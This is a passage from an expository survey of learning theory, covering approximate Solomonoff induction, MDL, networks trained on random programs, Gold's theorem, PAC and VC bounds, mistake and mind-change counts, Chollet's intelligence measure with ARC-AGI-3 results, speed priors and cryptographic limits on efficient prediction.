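Calling a method an approximation to Solomonoff induction rules out very little unless one fixes the machine. The machine V from the previous section runs ordinary programs only if its input starts with 20 zeros. On any other input, it can use the remaining bits as coin tosses to generate a sequence with the probabilities of some computable measure p, such as Laplace's rule. This machine's version of M then gives every string a probability within 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the one p gives. Every computable predictor, however poor, is therefore a close approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine.

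Requiring a natural machine would rule out this trick, but every attempt to single one out leaves a choice. Even on one machine, two ways of approximating M can disagree forever. A known rate of approximation would help more, such as a rule for how long to run a program before its estimate of M(x) is accurate to within a millionth. But no computable rule of this kind exists, since it would make M computable.

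Differences in the probability of whole strings are also a poor measure of closeness. Most strings of 100 bits have probabilities far below a millionth, so two predictors can agree to within a millionth on all of them and still make opposite forecasts. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses expected log loss instead. It assumes that a predictor's expected total loss, on data drawn from a Bayesian mixture, is at most η bits higher than the mixture's. It then bounds the predictor's total squared error, summed over both possible bits and all steps.

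For a source with prior weight w, the expected total error is at most about 0.7 log₂(1/w) for the exact mixture and about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) for the approximate predictor. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and η is 0.01 bits, these bounds are about 14 and 11,500. But averaged over sources drawn at random from the prior, the approximation adds at most 0.7η to the error, which is 0.007 here.

A simple construction shows that the gap between these figures is real. Suppose the first bits of a sequence have a probability of only 2⁻²⁰ under the mixture. A second predictor copies the mixture's forecasts everywhere, except that after those first bits it gives 1/2 to each bit for the next 10,485 steps of the sequence. This change adds at most one bit of loss per step, and the data begin this way with a probability of about one in a million, so the expected added loss is below 0.01 bits. On the chosen sequence, however,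 the copy accumulates a squared error of about 5,240. Li and Teng prove that, for the mixture over all computable measures, infinitely many sources allow errors of the order of η/w. They used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they say they checked. The construction above, at least, is easy to verify by hand.

Approximation also makes the choice of machine matter more. If the complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, an exact mixture for one machine has an average extra error of order c on sources drawn from the other's prior. For an approximate mixture, Li and Teng's bound adds a term of order 4ᶜη, where the factor 4ᶜ is about a trillion when c = 20.

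Together with the diagonal argument, their theorem implies that no computable predictor stays within a fixed number of bits of the universal mixture forever. If one did, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence, but its error is infinite on its diagonal sequence. Li and Teng's bounds apply to real learners because they also hold for sequences of a fixed length, where a computable predictor can stay close to the mixture.

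### Selecting one hypothesis instead of mixing

Mixing over a large class takes a lot of computation, so many practical methods select a single hypothesis. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the forecaster selects the hypothesis with the smallest sum of its length in bits and its log loss on the data so far. It uses this hypothesis for the next prediction and then selects again. If the selection is exact and the true source is in the class, the expected total squared error is finite.

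Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, study what happens when the search finds only a nearly optimal hypothesis. They multiply the hypothesis's length by a factor λ, where λ = 1 is standard MDL. The selected hypothesis may score worse than the best by up to C bits, however much data there is (additive slack), or by up to a fixed percentage (multiplicative slack).

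With an additive slack of C bits, the expected total error stays finite if λ is at least 1. It is then at most 336λ × 2^(C/λ)/w, where w is the weight of the true source. For standard MDL with w = 2⁻²⁰ and a slack of three bits, this bound is about 2.8 billion, compared with 14 for the exact mixture. Li and colleagues show that the dependence on C and w is close to the best possible in the worst case.

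If λ is below 1, total error can be infinite even when the slack is only additive. Suppose the data are 1,000 fair coin tosses and λ is 1/2. The fair-coin hypothesis scores about 1,000 bits, nearly all of it log loss. A hypothesis that lists the 1,000 tosses has no log loss and is about 1,000 bits long, but λ halves the contribution of length, so it scores about 500. The selector may therefore keep choosing hypotheses that list the past tosses and make a confident, arbitrary forecast of the next one. Its error is then constant at each step, so the total is infinite.

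Multiplicative slack can fail for every λ. After a million fair tosses, the best score is about a million bits, so a slack of 1% allows 10,000 extra bits. A model that gives 1 a probability of 0.55 scores only about 7,250 bits worse than the fair-coin model on such data, so the selector may keep using it forever. These are worst cases, and another selector with the same slack might choose well, but they show that compressing the data to within 1% of the optimum does not guarantee that forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

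The positive theorem holds for any list of hypotheses that contains the true source. If the list contains all computable measures, the diagonal argument again rules out a computable selector with fixed additive slack, because the selector's total error would have to be finite on its own diagonal sequence. A program can meet the condition only for a narrower class, in which it can verify that it is within C bits of the best score.

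### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff induction with neural networks. No predictor has a lower expected log loss on data from a mixture than the mixture itself, so a network that minimises this loss should predict as the mixture does. The researchers generated the training data by running random programs, and they cut off any that reached 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols because some programs never stop.

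Grau-Moya and colleagues used a language with seven instructions and 17 output symbols, and skipped unmatched brackets so that every random program was valid. Each network trained on 128 sequences at a time for 500,000 steps, a total of 64 million sequences. They prove that such training converges to the normalised version of M if the data and the limits on programs grow without bound, the network can represent the result, and training finds it. They acknowledge that the assumptions about the network are unrealistic and make the conclusion tautological.

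Nobody can measure how far a trained network is from M, so the experimenters compared the networks with an upper limit on M's loss. They took the program that generated each test sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and calculated the log loss implied by the shortened program's prior probability. M's loss can be no higher, because M also counts every other program that prints the sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit without access to the programs, and larger networks generally did better. But the limit is loose, so a network with a loss below it may still be far from M.

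A second experiment used sources for which an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the optimal Bayesian forecast. In each source, the probability of the next bit depended on a varying number of preceding bits. After training on these sources, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) matched the algorithm on 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. This is good evidence that networks can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture over a limited class of sources. On sequences of 1,024 bits, however, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better.

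Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on random programs helps with other problems. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the Transformers showed a small gain in accuracy. This suggests that random programs contain some reusable patterns, but not that the networks can learn every computable pattern.

### Searching for useful programs

Most random programs print nothing interesting. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, therefore trained a second network, the generator, to propose programs for the first network, the learner, to predict. The generator's reward was high when learning from an output would push the learner's parameters along the line in which they had moved during the second half of training so far. Rewarding outputs for being hard to predict would have favoured random noise. A penalty kept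 the generator close to a prior that favours short programs.

The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech, music and DNA improved steadily with more computation. On text, ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the loss above a fitted floor, compared with 10% to 20% in published results for networks trained on real data. These figures compare only rates of improvement. Cowsik and colleagues expect the floor to be higher without natural data, because computation alone cannot supply particular facts about the world.

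For comparison, they trained learners on programs drawn from a fixed prior over the same language, which is closer to Solomonoff's method. These learners improved much more slowly. The experimenters found no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences in 164 million programs from the fixed prior, whereas the generator had produced all four kinds by round 512. Learners trained on a hand-designed family of grammars did better than those trained by self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

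Cowsik and colleagues made limited use of natural data, choosing settings such as the learning rate based on the loss on samples of text and DNA. They chose the reward after trying several at small scale. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the results hold for large ones.

These results count against a literal reading of the gold-standard argument. With limited computation, learners trained on faithful samples from a universal prior predicted natural data worse than learners whose training data departed from it. Li and Teng's bounds suggest this may be because a network can have a small average gap from the mixture while doing badly on sources with tiny weights, and natural sources probably have tiny weights under a prior over short programs. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

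The same theory suggests remedying this by adding data from the sources that matter. If a family of sources supplies a share α of the training data, the bound on its average extra error is of order log(1/α) + η/α, however rare the family was under the original prior. Cowsik and colleagues tried a related approach, training networks on natural data after self-play. On audio recordings, these networks converged after about 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for networks that started from random parameters. These counts exclude the computation used for self-play, and the difference in loss had become small by the end of training.

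## Efficiency in samples, mistakes and changes of mind

Self-play gave networks an early advantage on audio recordings, but little of it remained by the end of training. That early advantage would not count under a criterion based only on whether a learner eventually succeeds. Formal learning theory began with such a criterion, and much of its later work consists of ways to count the samples a learner uses, or the mistakes and changes of mind it makes, before it succeeds.

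### Success in the limit

E. Mark Gold's *Language identification in the limit* (1967) defines a language as a set of sentences. A learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, with every sentence appearing at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language in the limit if its guess is always correct from some point on. It learns a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class and every order of presentation.

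Gold showed that no learner can learn certain very simple classes from examples alone. Let L₁ contain only the sentence *a*, let L₂ contain *a* and *aa*, and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of *a*'s. The proof, which Johnson sets out in *Gold's Theorem and cognitive science*, constructs a presentation that defeats whatever learner one picks:

1. Repeat the single sentence of L₁ until the learner guesses L₁. It must do so at some point, because otherwise it fails to learn L₁.
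2. Present the sentences of L₂ over and over until the learner guesses L₂, then do the same with L₃, and so on.
3. If the learner always catches up, the presentation eventually contains every string of *a*'s, so the language is L∞. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, so it has not identified L∞.

Without L∞ the class is easy to learn, since the learner can guess the smallest language that contains everything it has heard so far. Johnson corrects several writers who took the theorem to show that complex grammars are unlearnable, or that only learners without built-in biases fail. Any single language is learnable, however complex, because a learner that always guesses English identifies English. The proof covers every learner, whatever its biases or memory.

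The same standard applies to scientific questions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black. Using a bold method, the ornithologist answers yes until a raven of another colour appears, and so settles on the right answer in every case. A sceptical method that never goes beyond the evidence fails if all ravens are black, because the ornithologist never concludes that they are.

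Some questions have answers that no finite set of observations can refute, such as whether all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. A learner can still succeed by switching its answer whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. In general, a learner can identify the correct answer exactly when each possible answer is equivalent to a list of alternatives, each of which observations could refute. For example, "all but finitely many swans are white" is equivalent to "at most one swan is black, or at most two, or at most three", and so on.

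Like reliability, identification in the limit allows any finite run of bad answers. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected to such standards on this ground in 1991. The learner also gets no signal that it has settled on the right answer. The bold ornithologist may have had the right answer since the first raven, but never knows that the next raven won't refute it.

In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (2001) treats fast convergence and steady convergence (convergence without retractions) as aims in their own right. How much these aims constrain a learner depends on whether one counts samples, mistakes or changes of mind.

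### Counting examples

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard way to count examples in 1984. It uses the mango buyer's setting, with independent examples from one unknown distribution, and for now assumes that some classifier in the learner's class labels every case correctly. The learner learns the class if, for any error level ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size at which it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a classifier with a true risk of at most ε. The same sample size must work for every distribution and whichever classifier in the class is correct. Such a learner is probably (1 − δ) approximately (ε) correct, or PAC. Valiant also required it to run in a reasonable time, a condition that belongs with the limits on computation.

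For a finite class of N classifiers, a short argument gives a sufficient sample size:

1. A classifier with a true risk above ε labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. There are at most N such classifiers, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most N × e^(−εn).
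3. This is at most δ if n is at least (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, a learner can return any classifier in the class that fits the sample. Suppose a doctor describes patients by 20 yes-or-no features and looks for a rule such as "fever and no cough". Such a rule, called a conjunction, requires each feature to be present, requires it to be absent, or ignores it, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. For 10% error and 95% confidence, the bound is (22.0 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 250 patients. The features can combine in over a million ways, so the doctor needs to see at most one in four thousand combinations.

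We can now work out how much efficiency a learner loses by considering more hypotheses. If no program is the beginning of another, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of up to 1,000 bits. The largest possible class contains every function from the 20 features to yes or no, of which there are 2 to the power 1,048,576. The last column below shows the sample size at which the expected risk of empirical risk minimisation is at most 10 percentage points above that of the best classifier in the class. We calculate it from the bound √(ln N/(2n)), without assuming that some classifier is perfect.

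| Class | ln N | Examples if some classifier is perfect | Examples if none need be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions over 20 features | 22 | 250 | 1,100 |
| Programs of up to 1,000 bits | 693 | 6,960 | 34,700 |
| All functions of 20 features | 726,817 | 7.3 million | 36 million |

Moving from conjunctions to programs multiplies the number of hypotheses by a number with 292 digits, but the number of examples only by 28. Each additional bit of program length costs about seven examples at this level of error. Considering every function, by contrast, leads to a sample size larger than the number of possible cases, so the learner might as well look up each one. In examples, then, a learner can afford to be very general as long as it has some limit. (The table leaves out the work of finding a program that fits, which is where the real expense lies.)

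A learner doesn't have to fix the limit in advance. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a principle, often called Occam's razor, that a short hypothesis fitting the observed labels is unlikely to generalise poorly. The proof changes one step of the argument above. It allots a program of ℓ bits a failure probability of δ × 2^(−ℓ), instead of dividing the total failure probability δ equally among the classifiers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program that fits n examples has a true risk of at most (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. If the shortest program that fits 377 patients has 50 bits, its risk is at most 10%, even if the learner would have searched programs of up to a million bits.

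This theorem connects short descriptions with good predictions, but like the regret bound for mixtures, it holds equally for any code the learner chose before seeing the data. It shows how much the learner can trust a short program that fits the data, but gives no reason to expect that such a program exists.

### Infinite classes

Many useful classes are infinite, so a bound that depends on ln N is useless for them. Suppose the learner considers only softness, and each rule has the form "good if the softness is at least t" for some number t between 0 and 1. The learner uses the softness of the hardest good mango in the sample as its threshold, so it misclassifies only mangoes between the true threshold and its own. Its risk exceeds 10% only if none of the n examples falls in the range just above the true threshold that contains a tenth of all mangoes, which happens with probability at most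 0.9ⁿ. Thirty examples are therefore enough for 95% confidence, even though there are infinitely many possible thresholds.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the general measure in the late 1960s. A class shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after the two, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any single mango but no two, because no threshold calls the softer mango bad and the harder one good. Straight lines in the square of colour and softness have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate any three mangoes that don't lie on a line in all eight ways, but no four mangoes in all sixteen.

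According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the central theorem of the field is that a class has a finite VC dimension if and only if, on a large enough sample, the empirical errors of all its classifiers are probably close to their true risks. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) recall in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that if a class contains a perfect classifier, the lowest worst-case error any learner can achieve with n examples is of the order of the VC dimension divided by n.

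Programs of unlimited length have an infinite VC dimension, since a program can contain a table of labels for any finite set of cases. The no-free-lunch count therefore applies again if the learner sets no limit on its programs, and no sample size guarantees a low error in every world. For a sample of n examples, take 2n equally probable cases and label each by tossing a fair coin. The learner sees at most n of the cases and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Since this is an average over labellings, at least one fixed labelling must give an expected error of 1/4 or more, and some program produces that labelling.

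### Learning curves in a fixed world

The last argument picks a new data distribution for each sample size. Bousquet and colleagues object that this is too pessimistic, because in practice the distribution stays the same while the learner collects more data. A learning curve shows how the expected error for one distribution falls as the sample grows. The PAC bound describes only the highest error across all these curves at each sample size, and every individual curve may fall much faster than this maximum.

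For example, suppose that in the doctor's world every wrong conjunction mislabels at least 1% of patients. The probability that at least one wrong conjunction fits all n patients is then at most 3²⁰ × 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4% for 2,500 patients and about one in two trillion for 5,000. By contrast, doubling the sample would only halve the worst-case bound.

Bousquet and colleagues ask how fast a learner can make its error fall in every world in which some classifiers in the class have an error of zero or arbitrarily close to it. The constants may differ from world to world. They prove that, leaving aside trivially small classes, there are only three possibilities:

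- The error falls exponentially, as it does for every finite class. It also does so for thresholds on the whole numbers, because any number that matters has a positive probability and soon turns up.
- The error falls like 1/n. Thresholds on the real line are an example, since n examples from a continuous distribution typically leave a gap of about 1/n around the true threshold.
- The error goes to zero, but no rate holds in every world. However slow a rate one names, some world makes the learner slower.

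These rates have little to do with the VC dimension. For example, consider an endless row of boxes containing one item, two items, three items and so on, with a class of classifiers that each pick out some of the items in a single box. The class has infinite VC dimension because it shatters every box. But the first positive example shows which box the correct classifier uses, and only finitely many classifiers use that box, so the error falls exponentially in every world.

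The class of all programs that label every possible input falls under the third possibility, but the error can decrease arbitrarily slowly only if no program is exactly right and longer and longer programs come ever closer. If some program labels every case correctly, and the learner always returns the shortest program that fits the data, the error decreases exponentially. This is because only finitely many programs are as short as the correct one, and each of those that errs with positive probability soon fails to fit.

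Choosing any classifier that fits the sample is nearly optimal by the PAC standard but can do very badly by this one. Bousquet and colleagues give examples of classes that can be learned at an exponential rate, but on which some learners that always fit the sample are arbitrarily slow.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extended the theory to cases where the class may contain no near-perfect classifier. For finite classes, the learner's excess error over the best classifier in the class falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. For infinite classes, it again falls at one of three rates: almost exponentially, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly.

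Such a rate describes a real learning process better than the PAC bound does, but it is less useful to the person running it. If two conjunctions disagree about only one patient in a million, the learning curve is still exponential, but it hardly falls over the first hundred thousand patients. The constants depend on the unknown world, so the doctor can't work out from the theorem whether 250 patients are enough or even a million are too few. Learning curves are therefore open to the same old complaint as success in the limit, that the doctor can't use them to decide when to stop, as a PAC bound would allow.

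### Counting mistakes

If the examples are not independent draws from a single distribution, the true risk may not be defined, but one can still count the learner's mistakes. Suppose an adversary chooses the cases, and the learner must label each one before seeing the correct label. The learner knows only that one of N classifiers is always right.

The halving algorithm starts with N classifiers, one of which is assumed to be correct, and predicts by majority vote among those that have been right so far. Each time it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining classifiers were wrong and are eliminated. The correct classifier always remains, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes. This limit is 31 mistakes for conjunctions over 20 features and 1,000 for programs of up to 1,000 bits, regardless of the order or number of cases.

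The votes can also have different weights. If a program of k bits starts with weight 2^(−k) and the algorithm predicts whatever the heavier side predicts, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. A correct program of k bits keeps its weight, so the algorithm makes at most k mistakes. Solomonoff's bound on expected errors, k ln 2 plus a constant, has the same form because both bounds depend on the logarithm of the correct program's starting weight.

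The logarithm of the number of classifiers can greatly overstate the difficulty of learning. Suppose exactly one of a million keys opens a safe, and the learner must predict whether each key will work before trying it. There are a million hypotheses, so the halving bound is 19 mistakes. But a learner that predicts "no" for every key makes only one mistake, on the key that opens the safe.

In 1988, Nick Littlestone found the exact number of mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. His definition uses trees with a case at each branching point and one branch for each label. For every path down a tree, some classifier in the class must give all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. An adversary can force that many mistakes by walking down the tree and declaring each of the learner's answers wrong.

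A learner can also keep its mistakes down to that number. For each new case, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the classifiers that would remain after each of the two labels, and predicts the label that leaves the larger dimension. If the current dimension is d, the two labels cannot both leave classifiers of dimension d, because joining their two trees under the new case would give a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and after d mistakes the remaining classifiers agree on every case.

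A threshold is much harder to learn when an adversary picks the examples than when they are drawn at random. 1,023 cases in a row allow 1,024 thresholds. The adversary can ask about the middle case, declare the learner's answer wrong, and repeat with the half that remains, which forces ten mistakes. On the real line there is always another point in the middle, so the adversary can force a mistake at every step, forever, although 30 random examples are enough for 10% error.

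On the whole numbers, the learner can call every number "below the threshold" until it makes a mistake. If the mistake comes at 1,000, only about 1,000 thresholds are left, and the halving algorithm makes at most nine or ten further mistakes. The total is always finite, but nobody can bound it in advance because the adversary may start with any number.

Bousquet and colleagues show that this game also determines the learning curves. A learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes, with or without an advance bound, exactly when the class has no tree of infinite depth. Any class with at least three classifiers and no such tree has an exponential learning curve in every world. Bousquet and colleagues prove this by running the learner that makes finitely many mistakes on several separate batches of random examples and combining the resulting classifiers. Classes with an infinite tree can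 be learned at a rate of 1/n at best.

### Counting changes of mind

Many scientists want a correct theory as well as correct forecasts, and a theory that keeps changing is hard to build on. Philosophers in the tradition that Gold and Putnam started therefore count how often a method changes its answer before it settles on one. The philosopher Kevin Kelly used this count to defend Occam's razor.

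*Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly, 2005) asks how a fixed bias towards simplicity could help anyone find a truth that may be complex, and dismisses the textbook answers as wishful, circular or irrelevant. In the abstract *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth*, Kelly makes the same complaint about the theory behind Solomonoff induction, which has a purported definition of simplicity but no explanation of why a bias towards it serves the search for truth better than some other bias.

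Suppose a botanist wants to know how many species of orchid grow on an island. She will find each species eventually, but she can never be sure she has found the last one. The simplest hypothesis at any time is that there are no species beyond those she has already seen. If she always adopts it, she starts by guessing zero and changes her mind once for each new species.

No method that is sure to find the right number can guarantee fewer changes of mind. Suppose no orchid appears until the botanist says "none". She has to say so eventually, or she would never get the right answer on an island without orchids. Then one species appears, and no other until she says "one", and so on. If there are three species, she has to change her mind at least three times.

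Now suppose a bolder botanist answers 0 before seeing any species and 1 after seeing the first, but conjectures three after seeing the second. If no third species turns up for a long time, she must eventually retreat to two, since two may be the truth. If the third then appears, she has to go back to three. She has then answered 0, 1, 3, 2 and 3, changing her mind four times instead of three. On an island with just two species, she changes her mind three times instead of twice. For any true number above one, she changes her mind more often in the worst case than the botanist who follows the razor.

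Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves as a general theorem that a method minimises its worst-case inefficiency if and only if it always chooses the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps it as long as it remains the simplest. The measures of inefficiency include how many times the method chooses a false answer, how many times it reverses its opinion and when it does so.

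Simplicity here depends on which observations could settle a question, not on the length of a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version removes hypotheses in rounds. The first round removes every hypothesis that some possible data would prove, given what the learner already assumes. Each later round removes every hypothesis that data could prove if those already removed were ruled out. The later a hypothesis is removed, the simpler it is. If the botanist knows that there are at most three species, "three" goes first, because finding three would prove it, followed by "two", "one" and "none". If removing every hypothesis takes n rounds after the first, the best guarantee any method can give is at most n changes of mind.

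Minimising changes of mind handles Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds without depending on the choice of language. Suppose either that all emeralds are green, or that those examined before some time are green and the later ones blue. A rule that says "all green" until a blue emerald appears changes its mind at most once. A rule that predicts a switch to blue after the third emerald may have to change to "all green", and then change again if a blue one appears later. Someone who had a single word for "green before the switch and blue after it" would count the same changes of mind.

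Schulte applied the theorem to a realistic problem, how physicists might infer conservation laws from the particle reactions they observe, and found that only one method minimises changes of mind. The method is to choose laws that allow every observed reaction and rule out as many others as possible. With n known particles, it needs at most n changes of mind. On the existing data, its laws make the same predictions as the Standard Model's conservation laws for quantities such as charge and baryon number.

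The botanist wants to know whether there really are two species, and the theorem doesn't make that any more likely. Her bolder colleague may also be lucky, find the third species at once, and end up with fewer changes of mind. Kelly accepts that the razor does not point to the truth. He says a fixed bias cannot do so, because it stays the same whatever the truth is. He compares the razor to the advice to take the motorway, which may start off in the wrong direction but still has fewer twists and turns than the back roads. The advice is good for a driver who does not yet know where the destination is, and someone choosing a theory is in the same position.

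That reply separates the value of simplicity from the claim that the world is simple. However, it relies on worst cases and on the choice of what to count against a method. A sympathetic critic writes in the online notebook entry *Occam's Razor* that Kelly and his collaborators had to define terms like "complexity" and "faster" in ways that are less than compelling, but expects these problems to be solvable. The choice of what to count matters because, if only changes of mind count, a botanist who wrongly says "two" for fifty years does as well as one who says it for a day. In the 2007 theorem, false answers and the times of the reversals also count, which avoids this problem.

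The ranking also depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for some other sets of possibilities, the same analysis favours predicting that green emeralds will give way to blue ones. If the learner will eventually see the function's value at all 19 inputs, the data will prove whichever function is true, so the identity and the cubic both go in the first round and neither is simpler. The method with the fewest changes of mind waits until the data show which is true, but a learner who has to predict the value at 0 can't wait.

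Counting changes of mind also works badly for statistical hypotheses, because no number of tosses proves or refutes the claim that a coin is fair. For these hypotheses, Konstantin Genin considers a different kind of reversal, a drop in the probability of reaching the true conclusion as the sample grows. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting that a vaccine works with 1,000 patients, but only an 80% chance with 1,500. Common statistical tests can behave like this. Genin shows that in many situations a method can keep every such drop below a chosen limit, and derives a version of Occam's razor from that requirement.

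### Efficiency as a definition of intelligence

These counts don't adjust for the learner's starting point. A learner that considers only the correct conjunction needs no examples, makes no mistakes and never changes its mind, even though it has learned nothing. François Chollet tried to correct for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

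The formal version uses algorithmic information theory to define three quantities, each a fraction of the complexity of the shortest program that solves a task at the required level. Prior knowledge is the fraction that the learner's starting state already supplies. Experience is the fraction that its training data add. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing given both the starting state and the shortest program that does best on the training situations. Apart from some weights and averages, a learner's score on a task it has mastered is the difficulty divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience.

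For example, suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task whose difficulty is 0.25 for both. The first starts with 0.1 of the solution and gets 0.4 from its data, while the second starts with 0.4 and gets 0.1 from its data. Both score 0.25/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5. The second learner needs less data only because it started with more of the solution.

Because the definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, its three fractions are uncomputable and depend on the choice of universal machine. Prior knowledge is particularly hard to measure. For a network trained on much of the internet, one would have to know how much its parameters shorten the solution to a task its designers have never seen. Ebtekar and colleagues' information vantage point is also meant to capture prior knowledge, and is just as uncomputable. Chollet's practical answer was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark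 of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, and is meant to require only basic knowledge of objects, counting and geometry, so that people and machines start roughly level.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score of a leading AI model at the release in March 2026 was 0.5%. The foundation's later reports, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), give 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Such a large, fast rise makes it hard to maintain that these models cannot pick up unfamiliar tasks. But on the same day Astra also scored 99.9% when it was connected to the environments through different software, which included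 features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. On Chollet's definition, whatever those features contribute to the solutions counts as prior knowledge, and the scores do not measure that contribution.

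## Standards for learners with limited computation

Chollet's definition counts a learner's data and prior knowledge against it, but not its computing time, which sample bounds also omit. A learner that checked all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of up to 1,000 bits would never finish, however few examples it needed. Criteria that a computable learner can meet either compare it with weaker rivals or guarantee less, and several still take far too much computing time to meet.

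### Priors that penalise slow programs

Solomonoff's M gives two programs of equal length the same weight, even if one prints its output in a second and the other takes longer than the age of the universe. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving slow programs less weight. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed his prior and a simpler variant, which gives a string x the probability

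S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x, and each program counts under the same condition as in M.

Unlike M, this prior is computable. One can run all programs for T steps and add up the shares of those that have printed x. The programs that need longer contribute at most 1/T in total, because their weights add up to at most 1 before they are divided by running time. This gives a known bound on the error, which is not available for M.

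The proof of the regret bound still works for S. If a k-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in t(n) steps, S assigns those bits a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ/t(n), so its total log loss is at most k + log₂ t(n). For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, the bound is about 140 bits over a million observations, compared with 100 for M. Schmidhuber's version in effect counts the length of each program twice, which raises the bound to about 240 bits.

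The speed prior S is computable, so it has a diagonal sequence, on which it loses at least one bit per step. But the bound shows that this sequence is extremely slow to generate. If a k-bit program prints the first n bits in t(n) steps, then k + log₂ t(n) is at least n, so t(n) is at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With k = 100, the first 200 bits take at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The speed prior can therefore fail this badly only on sequences that no real computer could produce, whereas Laplace's rule fails on simple alternation.

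The same argument proves that no program can compute the forecasts of S quickly, since its diagonal sequence would then be quick to generate too. In the example, S gives the data a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴⁰, so the simple method of running all programs for T steps is useless until T exceeds 2¹⁴⁰. Filan and colleagues show that their variant is computable in doubly exponential time, and in exponential time on sequences that are quick to compute. It also predicts random data well, as long as a fast program can estimate the source's probabilities, but they left open whether Schmidhuber's original does too. The forum post *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* derives a weaker bound of the same kind for another computable induction over programs, and finds that it is still somewhat insensitive to the choice of universal machine.

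### Why cryptography rules out fast universal prediction

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on a task of size n is at most a fixed power of n, such as n³. Whether an efficient algorithm could predict every efficiently generated sequence depends on cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, a computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography would be insecure if they did not.

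Goldberg and colleagues define the prediction task as follows. An unknown randomised program of at most s bits prints a sequence of blocks within t steps. The learner sees the blocks so far and must produce a random next block whose distribution is within ε of the true one. It may fail on a fraction δ of the occasions. (The distance between two distributions here is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.)

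If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can do this for every source. Cryptographers can build a family of pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. Each pseudorandom function has a secret key and is quick to compute with that key, but without the key no efficient test can distinguish the function from one whose values are coin tosses. Suppose a source has a 128-bit key and repeatedly prints a random input followed by the function's value at that input (0 or 1).

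1. A learner with unlimited time can try all 2¹²⁸ keys. After 200 values, almost certainly only the right key fits, and the learner can predict every later value.
2. Suppose an efficient learner could predict the values correctly 51% of the time.
3. Anyone could then use the learner to test an unknown function. They would show it some inputs with their values, ask it for the value at a new input, and check the answer.
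4. The learner would be right 51% of the time for a pseudorandom function, but only 50% for a truly random one, whose value at a new input has nothing to do with the others.
5. Repeating the test would distinguish the two kinds of function, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

M's expected total loss on these values exceeds the minimum by at most the length of the source's program, which is 128 bits plus the instructions. An efficient learner loses about one bit on every value, because extracting the information in the data takes too long.

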